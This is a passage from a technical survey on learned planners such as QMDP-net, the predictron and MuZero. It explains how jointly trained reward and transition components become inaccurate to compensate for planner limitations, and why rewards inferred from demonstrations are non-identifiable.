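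Training alternated consistency updates with ordinary updates on labeled mazes, using 0, 1 or 9 consistency updates for each labeled one. With the same number of labels, more consistency updates gave lower errors. The mixture of estimates from different depths is often more accurate than the estimate from any single depth, so it can serve as a rough substitute for a label. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, found a similar benefit from averaging over depths in a different agent. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, that agent scored 22.0 when its training targets used the average, compared with 13.8 for one-step estimates and 4.2 for five-step estimates.

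But a consistency update has no information about the true return. Suppose that for some unlabeled input v⁰ = 8, r¹ = 7, γ¹ = 0.5 and v¹ = 10. The two estimates are then 8 and 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, and the mixture weights them equally. If gradient descent can adjust these four numbers separately, with equal learning rates and very small steps, they end up as follows:

| | v⁰ | r¹ | γ¹ | v¹ | g¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
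| Before | 8 | 7 | 0.5 | 10 | 12 |
| After | 8.04 | 6.96 | 0.11 | 9.99 | 8.04 |

The estimates meet near 8, not halfway at 10. As in the one-state planner, the discount changes much faster than the reward, so g¹ moves about a hundred times as fast as v⁰ and falls almost all the way from 12 to 8. If the true return was 12, the update has changed a correct estimate to agree with a wrong one. It has also cut the internal discount by almost four fifths without any evidence about the real discount. In a full predictron, shared weights and labeled examples would limit such damage, but the consistency update alone would not correct it, because its gradient is zero once the estimates agree.

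In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of update in agents that also learn from real rewards. They warn that "self-consistency is *not* all you need", since a model with zero reward and zero value everywhere is perfectly self-consistent. The most obvious version of the update, which adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation at once, performed poorly in Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban. They suspect it drew the model towards such trivial solutions. A version that holds one side fixed, as the predictron's update does, learned faster than the baseline in all but one of the games in that test.

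In small random decision problems, Farquhar and colleagues also started the reward component with errors of different sizes. As the errors grew, the benefit of the consistency update shrank faster than that of an older method that adjusts only the values. They attribute this to the consistency update making the parts agree, which lets errors spread from the reward into the transition model, and from there into the values.

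Disagreement between depths can still help flag inaccurate estimates if training doesn't suppress it. Filos and colleagues measured it in an agent that learned from real experience in five video games. Disagreement was low on levels the agent had trained on and higher on new ones, but it fell on new levels as the number of training levels grew. They use disagreement to guide exploration instead of directly training the agent to reduce it, so that the parts come to agree through real data. In a predictron trained with many consistency updates on unlabeled inputs, low disagreement on those inputs would be much weaker evidence of accuracy, because the updates reduce disagreement whether or not the estimates are right.

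## QMDP-net: wrong models that plan better

QMDP-net is a network for robots that don't know exactly where they are. Its planner makes a simplifying assumption that is often false, and it can get stuck even with the true rewards and transitions. A false reward or transition model can correct for this, much as penalties in the reward map of a value iteration network make up for missing walls. Training can therefore produce incorrect reward or transition models because their errors improve the plan.

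### Planning when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state. Instead it receives an observation o, which has probability Z(s,o) in state s. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives every state a probability, and a Bayesian filter updates the belief in two steps after each action:

b'(s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s), then new b(s') = Z(s',o) b'(s') / Σ Z(s,o) b'(s).

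Suppose a robot in cell A tries to move right to cell B, and such moves fail 20% of the time. The first step gives a belief of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A sensor that is correct 90% of the time then reports a wall on the left, and only A has one. Multiplying each belief by the probability of that report gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for A and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for B. Dividing each product by their sum gives probabilities of 69% for A and 31% for B.

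Exact planning with beliefs is intractable in general, because a plan has to allow for everything the robot might observe later. QMDP, an approximation from 1995, avoids this. It calculates Q(s,a) as if the robot could always see the state, then averages over the belief:

q(a) = Σ b(s) Q(s,a).

The QMDP approximation accounts for the robot's present uncertainty but assumes that all of it will disappear after the next action. It therefore gives an action no extra value for revealing where the robot is.

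In a small example, a robot stands between two doors. The goal is equally likely to be behind either door, and a hazard is behind the other. Going through the door to the goal gives a reward of 20, going through the door to the hazard gives −10, and both end the episode. Looking gives −1 and reveals the location of the goal, while staying gives −0.1 and reveals nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

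| Action | Q if the goal is on the left | Q if the goal is on the right | QMDP average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| Go right | −10 | 20 | 5 |
| Look | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Stay | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

QMDP assumes the robot will know the correct door on the next step whatever it does now, so QMDP chooses staying over looking because the penalty is smaller. Staying reveals nothing, so the robot stays forever and gets a total reward of −1. Looking first and then using the correct door would give 17.

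If the planner's reward component contains a false penalty of 2 for staying, the value of staying drops to 16, and the robot looks, goes through the correct door and earns the full 17. Any false penalty above 1 leads to the same behavior.

### A filter and a planner in one network

*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) combines a belief filter and the QMDP calculation in one trainable network. The filter contains a transition component, f_T, and an observation component. The planner has its own transition component, f_T', and a reward component. Both transition components are supposed to describe the same robot, but they have separate weights.

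In the grid-worlds, each transition component is a set of 3×3 filters, one per action. A softmax turns the filter weights into probabilities. As in a value iteration network, the filters are the same in every cell, so they can't represent a wall. A small convolutional network computes a reward for every cell and action from a picture of the obstacles, the goal and the initial belief. The planner then runs K Bellman updates, from 30 on 10×10 grids to 116 on 29×29 mazes, and averages the resulting Q values over the belief. A last layer turns the averages into action probabilities.

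The loss compares these probabilities only with an expert's actions. The network receives the initial belief, but training never provides the robot's true position, the correct later beliefs or a reward. For the navigation tasks, Karkus and colleagues trained it on 10,000 random environments with five demonstrations each, and tested it on 500 new ones.

### Better than QMDP on the true model

The researchers compared the network with QMDP running on the true model. They also trained a generic network without a planner, which combined convolutional layers with an LSTM memory. These are the percentages of trials in which each method reached the goal:

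| Task | QMDP, true model | QMDP-net | Generic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18×18 grid, noisy | 98.1% | 98.8% | 41.4% |
| 30×30 grid, no noise | 97.6% | 98.6% | 19.4% |
| 29×29 maze, no noise | 63.2% | 98.0% | 9.2% |
| 19×19 maze, noisy | 63.1% | 93.9% | 19.2% |
| Hallway2 | 37.3% | 82.9% | 77.8% |
| Grasping an object by touch | 98.3% | 99.6% | 92.8% |

QMDP already did well on the open grids, so there was little to gain. The mazes are harder because the robot has to turn before it can move in a new direction, and many places produce the same sensor readings. Hallway2 is an older benchmark designed to expose QMDP's weakness.

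The gap of 46 percentage points on Hallway2 is weaker evidence for compensation than it appears, because the generic network also did far better than QMDP there, although it had no reward or transition component that could compensate for anything. In the mazes, the generic network mostly failed, so the planner's structure clearly contributed to the result there.

The advantage also depended on how the researchers selected the demonstrations. The expert was QMDP running on the true model, and they kept only the runs that reached the goal. When they also included the failed runs, QMDP-net did no better than QMDP.

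Discarding the failures gives the network information about which behavior works, even though the loss contains no rewards. It removes the runs in which the robot stood still or went back and forth until time ran out. If the failures stay in the data, the demonstrations are exactly what QMDP does with the true components, so the loss does not favor correcting QMDP's assumption.

### Making it expensive to stand still

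To check that a false model could help, Karkus and colleagues changed the rewards by hand. They ran ordinary QMDP on the 29×29 maze with the altered rewards, then scored its behavior with the original ones.

| Rewards used for planning | Success | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 63.2% | 1.09 |
| "Stay" costs 20 times as much | 65.0% | 1.71 |
| "Stay" costs 50 times as much, "turn right" 10 times | 93.0% | 4.96 |

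With the true rewards, turning left may be good in some of the robot's possible positions and bad in others, and the reverse for turning right. On average both turns look worse than staying, so the robot stays and learns nothing new. A higher penalty for staying gets it moving, but that change alone raised success by less than two points. A robot that only avoids standing still can alternate between left and right turns, and the extra penalty for turning right probably helps by breaking that symmetry. But the third row also has a higher penalty for staying than the second, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

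The researchers compare the benefit of an incorrect model to that of reward shaping, but potential-based shaping couldn't have produced this benefit. Such shaping lowers every action value in a state by Φ(s), so QMDP's average for every action falls by the same amount, Σ b(s)Φ(s), and the robot makes the same choice. A change that frees the robot has to change the actions' relative values, so it can't be one of the output-preserving changes from the earlier section.

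### What the learned components looked like

Karkus and colleagues plotted the components of a network trained on the noisy 18×18 grid. Its beliefs followed the correct ones reasonably well. The transition probabilities in the planner differed from those in the filter, and the planner's action i did not match the robot's action i. The rewards were negative at obstacles and positive at the goal, but their values didn't match the true rewards of −10 for a collision, 20 for the goal and −0.1 for each step. The researchers add that each reward has to be interpreted together with the planner's transitions for the same action, because it represents what the robot receives after moving.

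Some of these differences may be harmless relabeling. The filter selects a transition using the number of the action the robot took, which ties each of its channels to a real action. But the planner's channels, like those in a value iteration network, have no fixed order.

The plots also come from a task in which QMDP with the true model succeeds 98.1% of the time, so they provide little evidence about how a network corrects QMDP's assumption. The errors in the rewards could just as well come from the missing walls, or from exchanges that leave the output unchanged.

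Karkus and colleagues found that sharing weights between the filter and the planner could make the policy worse, even though sharing might be expected to keep the planner's transitions accurate, because false transitions would also spoil the belief. They explain that separate weights allow each module to learn its own approximation.

### Matching errors to limitations

A follow-up study, *Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019), links particular errors in the components to particular limitations of the planner. The researchers simulated a robot in 19×19 mazes with furniture and trained the components in two ways. In separate training, each component learned to predict its own labeled data, so all of them were grounded. In joint training, the components learned together from demonstrated actions.

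| Limitation of the planner | Success, separate training | Success, joint training | Error found after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 25 Bellman updates | 59.0% | 97.8% | Actions carry the robot farther than they really do |
| Same transitions in every cell | 34.2% | 100% | Penalty for collisions is too large |
| QMDP with the location hidden | 63.8% | 99.6% | Large cost for "stay", asymmetric transitions |

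Both kinds of training reached 100% when the robot knew its location and the planner had none of these limitations. The demonstrations came from a near-optimal POMDP planner instead of QMDP. Joint training can therefore improve on QMDP without discarding failed demonstrations, provided the expert outperforms QMDP.

The same paper gives a small example. A robot in cell A has to move right to B before going down, because there is a puddle below A. Moves fail 40% of the time, the robot sees nothing after the start, and its planner acts as if the robot were in the most likely cell. After one attempt to move right, that cell is B, so the planner chooses to go down, even though there is a 40% chance that the robot is still in A.

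Joint training raised the model's failure probability above 50%. At 55%, the most likely cell after one move is still A, so the robot moves right again. After two attempts, the real chance that it is still in A is only 16%. The raised probability makes the planner's actions more cautious, so anyone who read it as a measurement would wrongly conclude that the robot's wheels slip more often than not.

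### Two reasons why a label can be wrong

The two-door example shows the difference between compensation and non-identifiability. Suppose an expert always looks first, and the planner applies a softmax directly to its action values. With the true cost of 0.1 for staying, the network gives looking a probability of 29%, and the loss on that move is 1.24. With a false cost of 2, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Training therefore moves the network away from the true components. This is compensation, because the false cost corrects for QMDP's assumption about future knowledge.

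The demonstrations don't determine which false components the network will learn, either. The penalty for staying can remain at 0.1 if the transition model ends the episode about 10.6% of the time when the robot stays. Staying is then still worth 16, and the other action values don't change. The false reward and the false transition model therefore give the same loss, so the components are non-identifiable.

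More demonstrations at the same two doors would solve neither problem. They would make the estimate of the expert's behavior more precise, but the true components would still fit worse than the false ones, and the two false versions would still fit equally well.

Compensation is present if the complete set of true components would fit the data less well than the learned set. When the two sets would fit equally well, a second loss that grounds the components can remove the ambiguity without worsening the best possible fit. When compensation is present, grounding makes that fit worse. In the hidden-location task, planners with fully grounded components reached the goal 63.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for planners with jointly trained ones.

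A better planner can remove the need for the model to compensate. With separately trained components, the near-optimal POMDP planner succeeded in every trial of that task, but it sometimes needed more than five minutes. Joint training avoids this delay, though Karkus and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the learned models less reusable.

The loss can also favor a false component when the rest of the system has no such limitation. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) for a family of losses that compare the value of a predicted next state with the value of the real one. Suppose the real next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. A correct model that samples its predictions also produces each value half the time, independently of the real outcome, so its average squared error is 50. A model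 that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of 25. The loss therefore favors the model that is falsely certain, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent the truth.

Their correction subtracts the variance of the model's own predictions, which can be estimated from several samples. In the example, both models then have a loss of 25. The false model no longer has the lower loss, but the two can't be told apart by their loss. In small random decision problems, corrected losses gave the most accurate values except when the environment was nearly deterministic.

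### Dynamics models trained for return

Compensation also occurs in systems that train only the dynamics model to improve decisions. *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* treats the converged action values as a function of the model. The implicit function theorem shows how a small change in the model affects those values, without backpropagation through every Bellman update. Ordinary differentiation then gives the effect on the policy and its return.

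In a test with two states and two actions, the researchers limited the size of the model's parameters so that it couldn't represent the true dynamics. Under this limit, a model trained to maximize return achieved a higher return than one trained to predict accurately. The paper states that even without the limit, the true model is "not identifiable" among those with the same optimal action values. In one example, the true transitions were random, but training found a deterministic model with the same optimal values.

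The larger experiments used CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score at most 500. The researchers used an approximate method that adjusts the model so that action values learned from its predictions satisfy the Bellman equation for real experience. In one test they reduced the model's hidden layers to between 1 and 12 units each. In another they kept the normal size and added between 16 and 512 noise variables to the state.

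One return-trained model with a single unit per hidden layer still led the agent to the full score of 500, even though it predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. Return-trained models with one or three units per layer predicted the next state less accurately than a randomly initialized model. A one-unit model trained for accurate prediction used its capacity to track changes in velocity, and its agent scored much lower. Return-trained models also performed better with the added noise variables.

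The predictions were wrong as descriptions of the cart, but they still served as useful training targets for the value network. An encoder that learned its own coordinates could also produce large prediction errors without harming the plan, but that doesn't explain the errors here, because the same value network takes both real and predicted states as input.

### Decision-focused models since 2025

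Operations researchers use the term decision-focused learning for training a predictive model to improve the decisions based on its predictions. Liu (2026) reviews this work in *Decision-Focused Learning* and stresses that more accurate predictions do not necessarily produce better decisions. Recent results give conditions under which predictive accuracy and decision quality conflict.

*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) studies digital twins, which model real systems so that people can compare policies. It proves that if the model can't represent the true dynamics, the version with the lowest prediction error will rank some policies wrongly for some reward function.

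In one example, an action a changes the state by a − a³ plus noise, but the model can only represent a straight line, βa. For actions spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting slope is β = 1 − 0.6 × 1.5² = −0.35. But the policies being compared use only the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and among these a larger action produces a larger increase. The best-fitting model therefore ranks the policies in reverse. Training that also penalized wrong rankings gave a positive slope, which ranks these policies correctly even though it is wrong for large actions.

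Across six simulated control tasks, their method reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong policy by 54%, from 4.08 to 1.88, while prediction error rose by 17%. The training objective still included a prediction loss, which kept the model partly tied to the data. This suggests that a decision-focused model doesn't have to become as unrealistic as the smallest CartPole models.

*All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions that a model must meet to produce optimal decisions, and proves that the best-fitting model need not meet them. One sufficient condition is that the expected optimal value of the next state under the model differs from its true value by the same constant for every state and action. An inaccurate model can meet this condition, which doesn't determine the model's parameters uniquely.

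In their battery example, the stored energy changes by the amount bought or sold, plus random noise. The average change is linear, but a model without noise must be nonlinear to give optimal decisions, because its curve makes up for the missing noise. In a simulated house with heat pumps, they started from a model fitted to data and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, which improved performance by about 9%.

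A component can also be inaccurate because the plan doesn't depend on it. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, added controlled errors to models of a small world with a key, a door and several irrelevant objects. Two models differed by 1% in total prediction error, yet one reached the goal 97% of the time and the other 37%. The successful model's errors were all in irrelevant details such as colors. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error in the variables that the planner used. A large total error is therefore poor evidence of compensation unless it affects variables that the planner uses.

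## Learning a planner and a reward together from demonstrations

In value iteration networks and QMDP-net, a wrong reward component did no harm as long as the agent acted well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward itself matters, because the aim is to infer what someone wants from their behavior, often so that a machine can pursue the same goal with its own planner. People plan imperfectly, so some researchers have tried to learn how the demonstrator plans, mistakes included, together with the reward. But a reward that makes sense only in combination with the demonstrator's planner is useless to a machine that plans differently.

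### Any reward can explain any behavior

Behavior alone can't separate a planner from a reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They assume the observer knows the environment and the demonstrator's action in every state, so further observation would add nothing. A planner p is any function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. They prove that for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner with p(R) = π. The proof needs only a planner that ignores its input and always returns π.

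Negating both the planner and the reward gives another pair that fits the demonstrations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner with (−p)(R) = p(−R) for every reward R. If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = π as well. A demonstrator who maximizes R therefore behaves exactly like one who minimizes −R.

In the corridor from the first section, where the demonstrator moves right in A and in B, at least four pairs fit:

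| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes total reward | 1 for entering C | Go to C |
| Minimizes total reward | −1 for entering C | Never enter C |
| Always moves right, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving right, 0 for moving left | Move right, even if the goal is on the left |

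The sign flip described earlier lets a value iteration network represent the second row as easily as the first.

When the planner is known, demonstrations in environments with different transitions can narrow down the reward, as a later section covers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing those transitions. Varying the transitions can't resolve the ambiguity in the second row, because maximizing R and minimizing −R lead to the same actions in every environment.

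Non-identifiability can lead to large regret, which is the return a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, including that one.

### Why simplicity does not select the true pair

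Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

Any program that produces a fitting pair becomes a program for the policy with one extra step, applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few extra steps to produce the planner "always return this policy" and a reward of 0, so this empty explanation is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Going from (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

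These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the empty ones, because a true description of a person has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity still can't distinguish R from −R.

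Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as program length, the planner that ignores its reward is still among the simplest. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, still allows some of the empty pairs. Requiring the two to be equally complex also fails, because a planner can ignore the reward in some states and follow it greedily in others, so the pair can divide the complexity in any proportion.

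*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, points out that more data never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. If an observer starts out thinking that R is three times as likely as −R, the ratio will still be three to one after a lifetime of observation. For two physical theories this would make no practical difference, because either could be used for prediction. But a machine that acts on the inferred reward would do opposite things depending on whether it inferred R or −R.

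Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers preferences needs "normative assumptions", which say what counts as roughly rational behavior or which rewards are likely. One way to get such assumptions is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she seems to want the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls when it is below 50%, she seems to want Bob to win. They add that this reasoning works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest. It is uncertain whether this holds for a planner trained end to end.

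### Fitting a planner and rewards to simulated demonstrators

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much of this problem appears in practice. They modeled the demonstrator's planner as a value iteration network with ten Bellman updates. The rewards were free inputs, one number per cell of each grid, and gradient descent adjusted them directly, without an encoder to compute them from a picture. The loss compared the network's action probabilities with the demonstrator's policy.

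The grids measured 14×14 cells, seven of which had nonzero reward, some positive and some negative. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, each giving the demonstrator's policy for one grid, and the researchers averaged the results over ten random seeds. Every grid had its own rewards, but all of them shared one planner. A planner that ignores its reward can't fit such data well unless it memorizes every grid. However, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the planner doesn't rule out a planner that minimizes −R.

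They simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. One kind of demonstrator planned optimally and five had a bias:

- Two discounted the future hyperbolically, like a person who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. The "naive" one did not foresee such reversals, and the "sophisticated" one planned around them.
- A myopic one looked only a few steps ahead.
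- An overconfident one and an underconfident one misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose better actions more often but not always.

The researchers changed the original network only by adding a convolutional layer that turns the reward input into a "proxy reward" before planning starts. Shah told the podcast host Filan (2020) that he had tried to work out by hand which weights would make the network plan optimally. He found that the original architecture couldn't plan optimally on his grids, but could with the extra layer. The trained network also improved a lot with this layer.

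The layer also adds freedom, because it can undo a change of sign or scale in the array labeled "reward". The planner's transition weights are free as well. Shah explained to Filan that the network could learn a warped version of the transitions, which becomes part of its model of how the demonstrator plans. This suits an overconfident demonstrator, whose mistake is a false belief about transitions, but the same weights can also compensate for errors in the reward.

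### Better predictions with a useless reward

Shah and colleagues evaluated the inferred rewards in two ways. They gave each one to an optimal planner and measured how much true reward the resulting policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and measured how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the demonstrator's actions. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator without noise:

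| Method | Actions predicted | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training from a planner trained to be optimal | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner trained first on tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The methods rank in almost the opposite order when judged by their learned rewards instead of their predictions. Joint training from a random start predicted actions best for all 12 demonstrators, so a researcher who chose a method by its predictions would have ended up with worthless rewards.

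Ties between actions explain part of this. If the goal is three cells up and three cells to the right on open ground, moving up first is as good as moving right first. The demonstrator may always prefer one of them, and even a correct reward doesn't determine which. A network with many adjustable weights can learn such habits from the demonstrations, but an exact planner can't, which probably helps explain its low score. Shah and colleagues note that ties make high accuracy difficult. However, the exact planner would still predict about half of the moves if two actions were tied. It scored 25.7%, and guessing among the five actions would give 20%, so something else probably lowered its score too.

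The 2.6% figure has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it isn't clearly different from zero. Shah told Filan that an arbitrary reward should earn about zero on average in these grids, because their rewards are fairly symmetric.

The appendix also lists the same figure, 2.6 ± 3.7, for all 12 demonstrators. This suggests that the policy for the inferred reward depended on the random starting values and not on the demonstrations, although a mistake in compiling the table could also explain the repetition. The rewards must have contained some information the learned planner could use, because otherwise it could hardly have predicted where the demonstrator was heading. Training may have changed the random starting rewards only slightly. The learned planner could have used those small changes, while an optimal planner would still have headed for whichever cell started with the highest reward.

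The small margin also indicates that the runs did not simply split between the true reward and its opposite. If five runs had earned about 88% and five about −88%, the average would also be near zero, but its standard error would be close to 30 points. Minimizing −R is the clearest proof that the reward is non-identifiable, but gradient descent seems to have found a less simple solution.

### What the starting point contributes

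Initialization made the difference between 2.6% and 88.5%. Before using any demonstrations, the researchers trained the planner to imitate 7,000 simulated policies of an optimal agent. They then held the planner fixed while inferring initial reward estimates from the demonstrations, and finally trained the planner and rewards together.

Initialization does not change the loss, so the sign-flipped version of any planner and its rewards still fits equally well. The researchers' penalty on large weights ignores signs, so it is also the same for both versions. Initialization therefore does not make the reward more identifiable. But gradient descent starts near a planner that maximizes reward, and to reach one that minimizes it, training would generally have to pass through planners that fit badly, such as one that hardly responds to reward. Training therefore tends to settle on a solution near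 its starting point, as it did in the one-state planner.

The choice of starting point assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Filan pointed out to Shah that how strongly this assumption affects the result would depend on incidental settings such as the step size and the length of training, and suggested penalizing the distance from an optimal planner's weights instead. Shah agreed that this would be easier to control and said that initialization was simply the first approach he had tried.

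Joint training after initialization did learn something from the demonstrations, but this was mostly that some demonstrators are noisy. Averaging the appendix figures over each group of six demonstrators gives the following percentages of the maximum reward:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Assume a noisy demonstrator | 74.6% | 84.8% |
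| Initialize as optimal, then train jointly | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Train the planner on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |

Joint training roughly matched the better of the two fixed assumptions in each group, without requiring advance knowledge of which was right. But the averages show little sign that it corrected for the systematic biases. Known rewards helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the method using them earned over 98%, compared with 76% to 77% for joint training.

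In that last method, the researchers fixed the rewards of 7,000 grids at their true values and trained only the planner, then kept the planner fixed while they inferred the rewards of the other 1,000 grids. This removes the ambiguity in sign, because a planner that minimizes reward can't fit the first set when given the true rewards. Known rewards raised the average result only from 86.4% to 89.5%, and Shah told Filan he had expected them to help far more.

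The planner itself seems to have been the bottleneck. When the researchers inferred rewards through an exact form of value iteration, made differentiable with a smooth maximum, the method earned 98.1% of the maximum reward for the optimal demonstrator. The main text compares this with 86.2% for the initialized method, but the appendix lists that figure for a variant that alternates between training the planner and the rewards, and 88.5% for joint training. The learned planner therefore scored about 10 to 12 percentage points lower, depending on the figure used. One reason may be that it ran only ten updates, half as many as Tamar and colleagues used on grids of similar size, so value from distant goals could hardly reach the agent.

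Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed. Learning the planner beat assuming the wrong one, but they judged this benefit much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. They recommend a middle ground between learning flexibly and relying on known facts about human biases. Their appendix makes the case for exact planning look weaker, since an exact planner is a good choice only when its model of the demonstrator is roughly right. Across all 12 demonstrators, the exact planner averaged only 71.9% because it failed on some of the noisy ones, scoring 8.7% on two of them.

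### Predicting the reward directly

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained a network to predict the reward map directly from the demonstrator's policy, without learning a planner. Like Shah and colleagues, they trained on tasks with known rewards. They reran the same grid benchmark with 5,000 tasks for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Over 30 trials, the direct method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator, and it matched or beat the planner trained on known rewards in each case. They suspect it does better because it doesn't have to approximate the demonstrator's planner and then search for rewards through that approximation.

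The direct method can even handle demonstrators who consistently do the wrong thing. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for a point offset from its goal, in the extreme case the goal's mirror image. Assuming competent behavior would lead to the wrong goal, but the method learned from its training labels how behavior related to reward. Policies trained on the inferred rewards were near-optimal as long as the behavior still determined the goal. In another test, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward.

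The labels address Armstrong and Mindermann's objection by supplying the missing assumption as data. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the method converges to the average reward among training cases with the same behavior. If a cell had a reward of 1 in half of those cases and −1 in the other half, the method would predict 0. The method also relies on new demonstrators behaving like those in the training data. When the labeled states did not cover the places a robot might explore, some inferred rewards had false peaks that the robot could exploit.

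### Unknown beliefs and changing demonstrators

People plan using their beliefs about what their actions will do, and observers usually don't know those beliefs either. In a world with two states and two actions, Rawat and Rust count nine unknowns (four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor), but the policy provides only two independent numbers. Economists often estimate the transitions from data by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

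Knowing the reward can let researchers infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. By also restricting the form of the beliefs, they could estimate from players' serve directions how the players thought each direction affected their chances. If some players also cared about looking impressive or saving energy, the method would wrongly attribute the effects of those preferences to their beliefs.

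Human feedback on an AI system raises the same difficulty, because it reflects what the evaluators believe the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) analyzes how far this feedback determines the true return when a model of the evaluators' beliefs is available, then relaxes the requirement to know that model exactly.

Recent methods also allow the demonstrator's planning to change while the reward stays the same. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) collects one set of demonstrations without guidance and another after directing the person's attention to features that the first set left unclear. It estimates how carefully the person attended to each feature separately for each set, but fits a single reward to both. This helps if the guidance changed only the person's attention. If it also changed what the person wanted, the method would model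 the change incorrectly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of someone who is still learning the task, whereas much of the earlier work on human errors assumed a fixed policy.

Beliefs and rewards remain hard to infer together. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for interacting agents, first estimates each agent's predictive beliefs from behavior and then infers the rewards given those beliefs. It leaves joint inference for future work. According to the paper, the estimated rewards depend largely on regularization and the choice of network in states the demonstrations don't cover.

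## MuZero: supervised rewards and values, unsupervised internal states

When a planner learns only from demonstrations, the data contain no rewards to check its reward component against. MuZero learns board games and Atari video games by playing them, so it has a record of every reward it earned. In Atari games, training fits each predicted reward to the real one. Training does not check the internal states against the real game in this way, and researchers who examined them found imagined states that match no possible position in the game, even in programs that played well.

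### Searching through internal states

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which is built from three functions. An encoder turns recent observations into an internal state. A dynamics function takes an internal state and an action and outputs a reward and the next internal state, so it combines the reward component with the transition model. A prediction function takes an internal state and outputs a value and a policy (a probability for each action).

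MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the encoded observation and moves down the tree, favoring actions that have led to high values and actions to which the policy output assigns high probability. When it reaches an untried action, the dynamics function computes one new reward and one new state, and the prediction function gives that state a value. The search adds this value to the rewards along the path, with discounting, and updates the average value of every action on the path. After 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.

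MuZero applies the real rules only at the root of the search tree, where it excludes illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, a simulation can put a stone on an occupied point or keep playing after the game is over.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first observation and runs the dynamics function for K = 5 steps, using the actions it really played. The loss is

L = Σ [ℓ_r(u, r) + ℓ_v(z, v) + ℓ_p(π, p)] + c‖θ‖²,

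where the sum runs over the steps, r, v and p are the network's outputs, u, z and π are their targets, and the last term is weight decay.

| Part | Target in Atari games | Target in board games |
|---|---|---|
| Reward r | Observed reward | None |
| Value v | Ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows | Final result |
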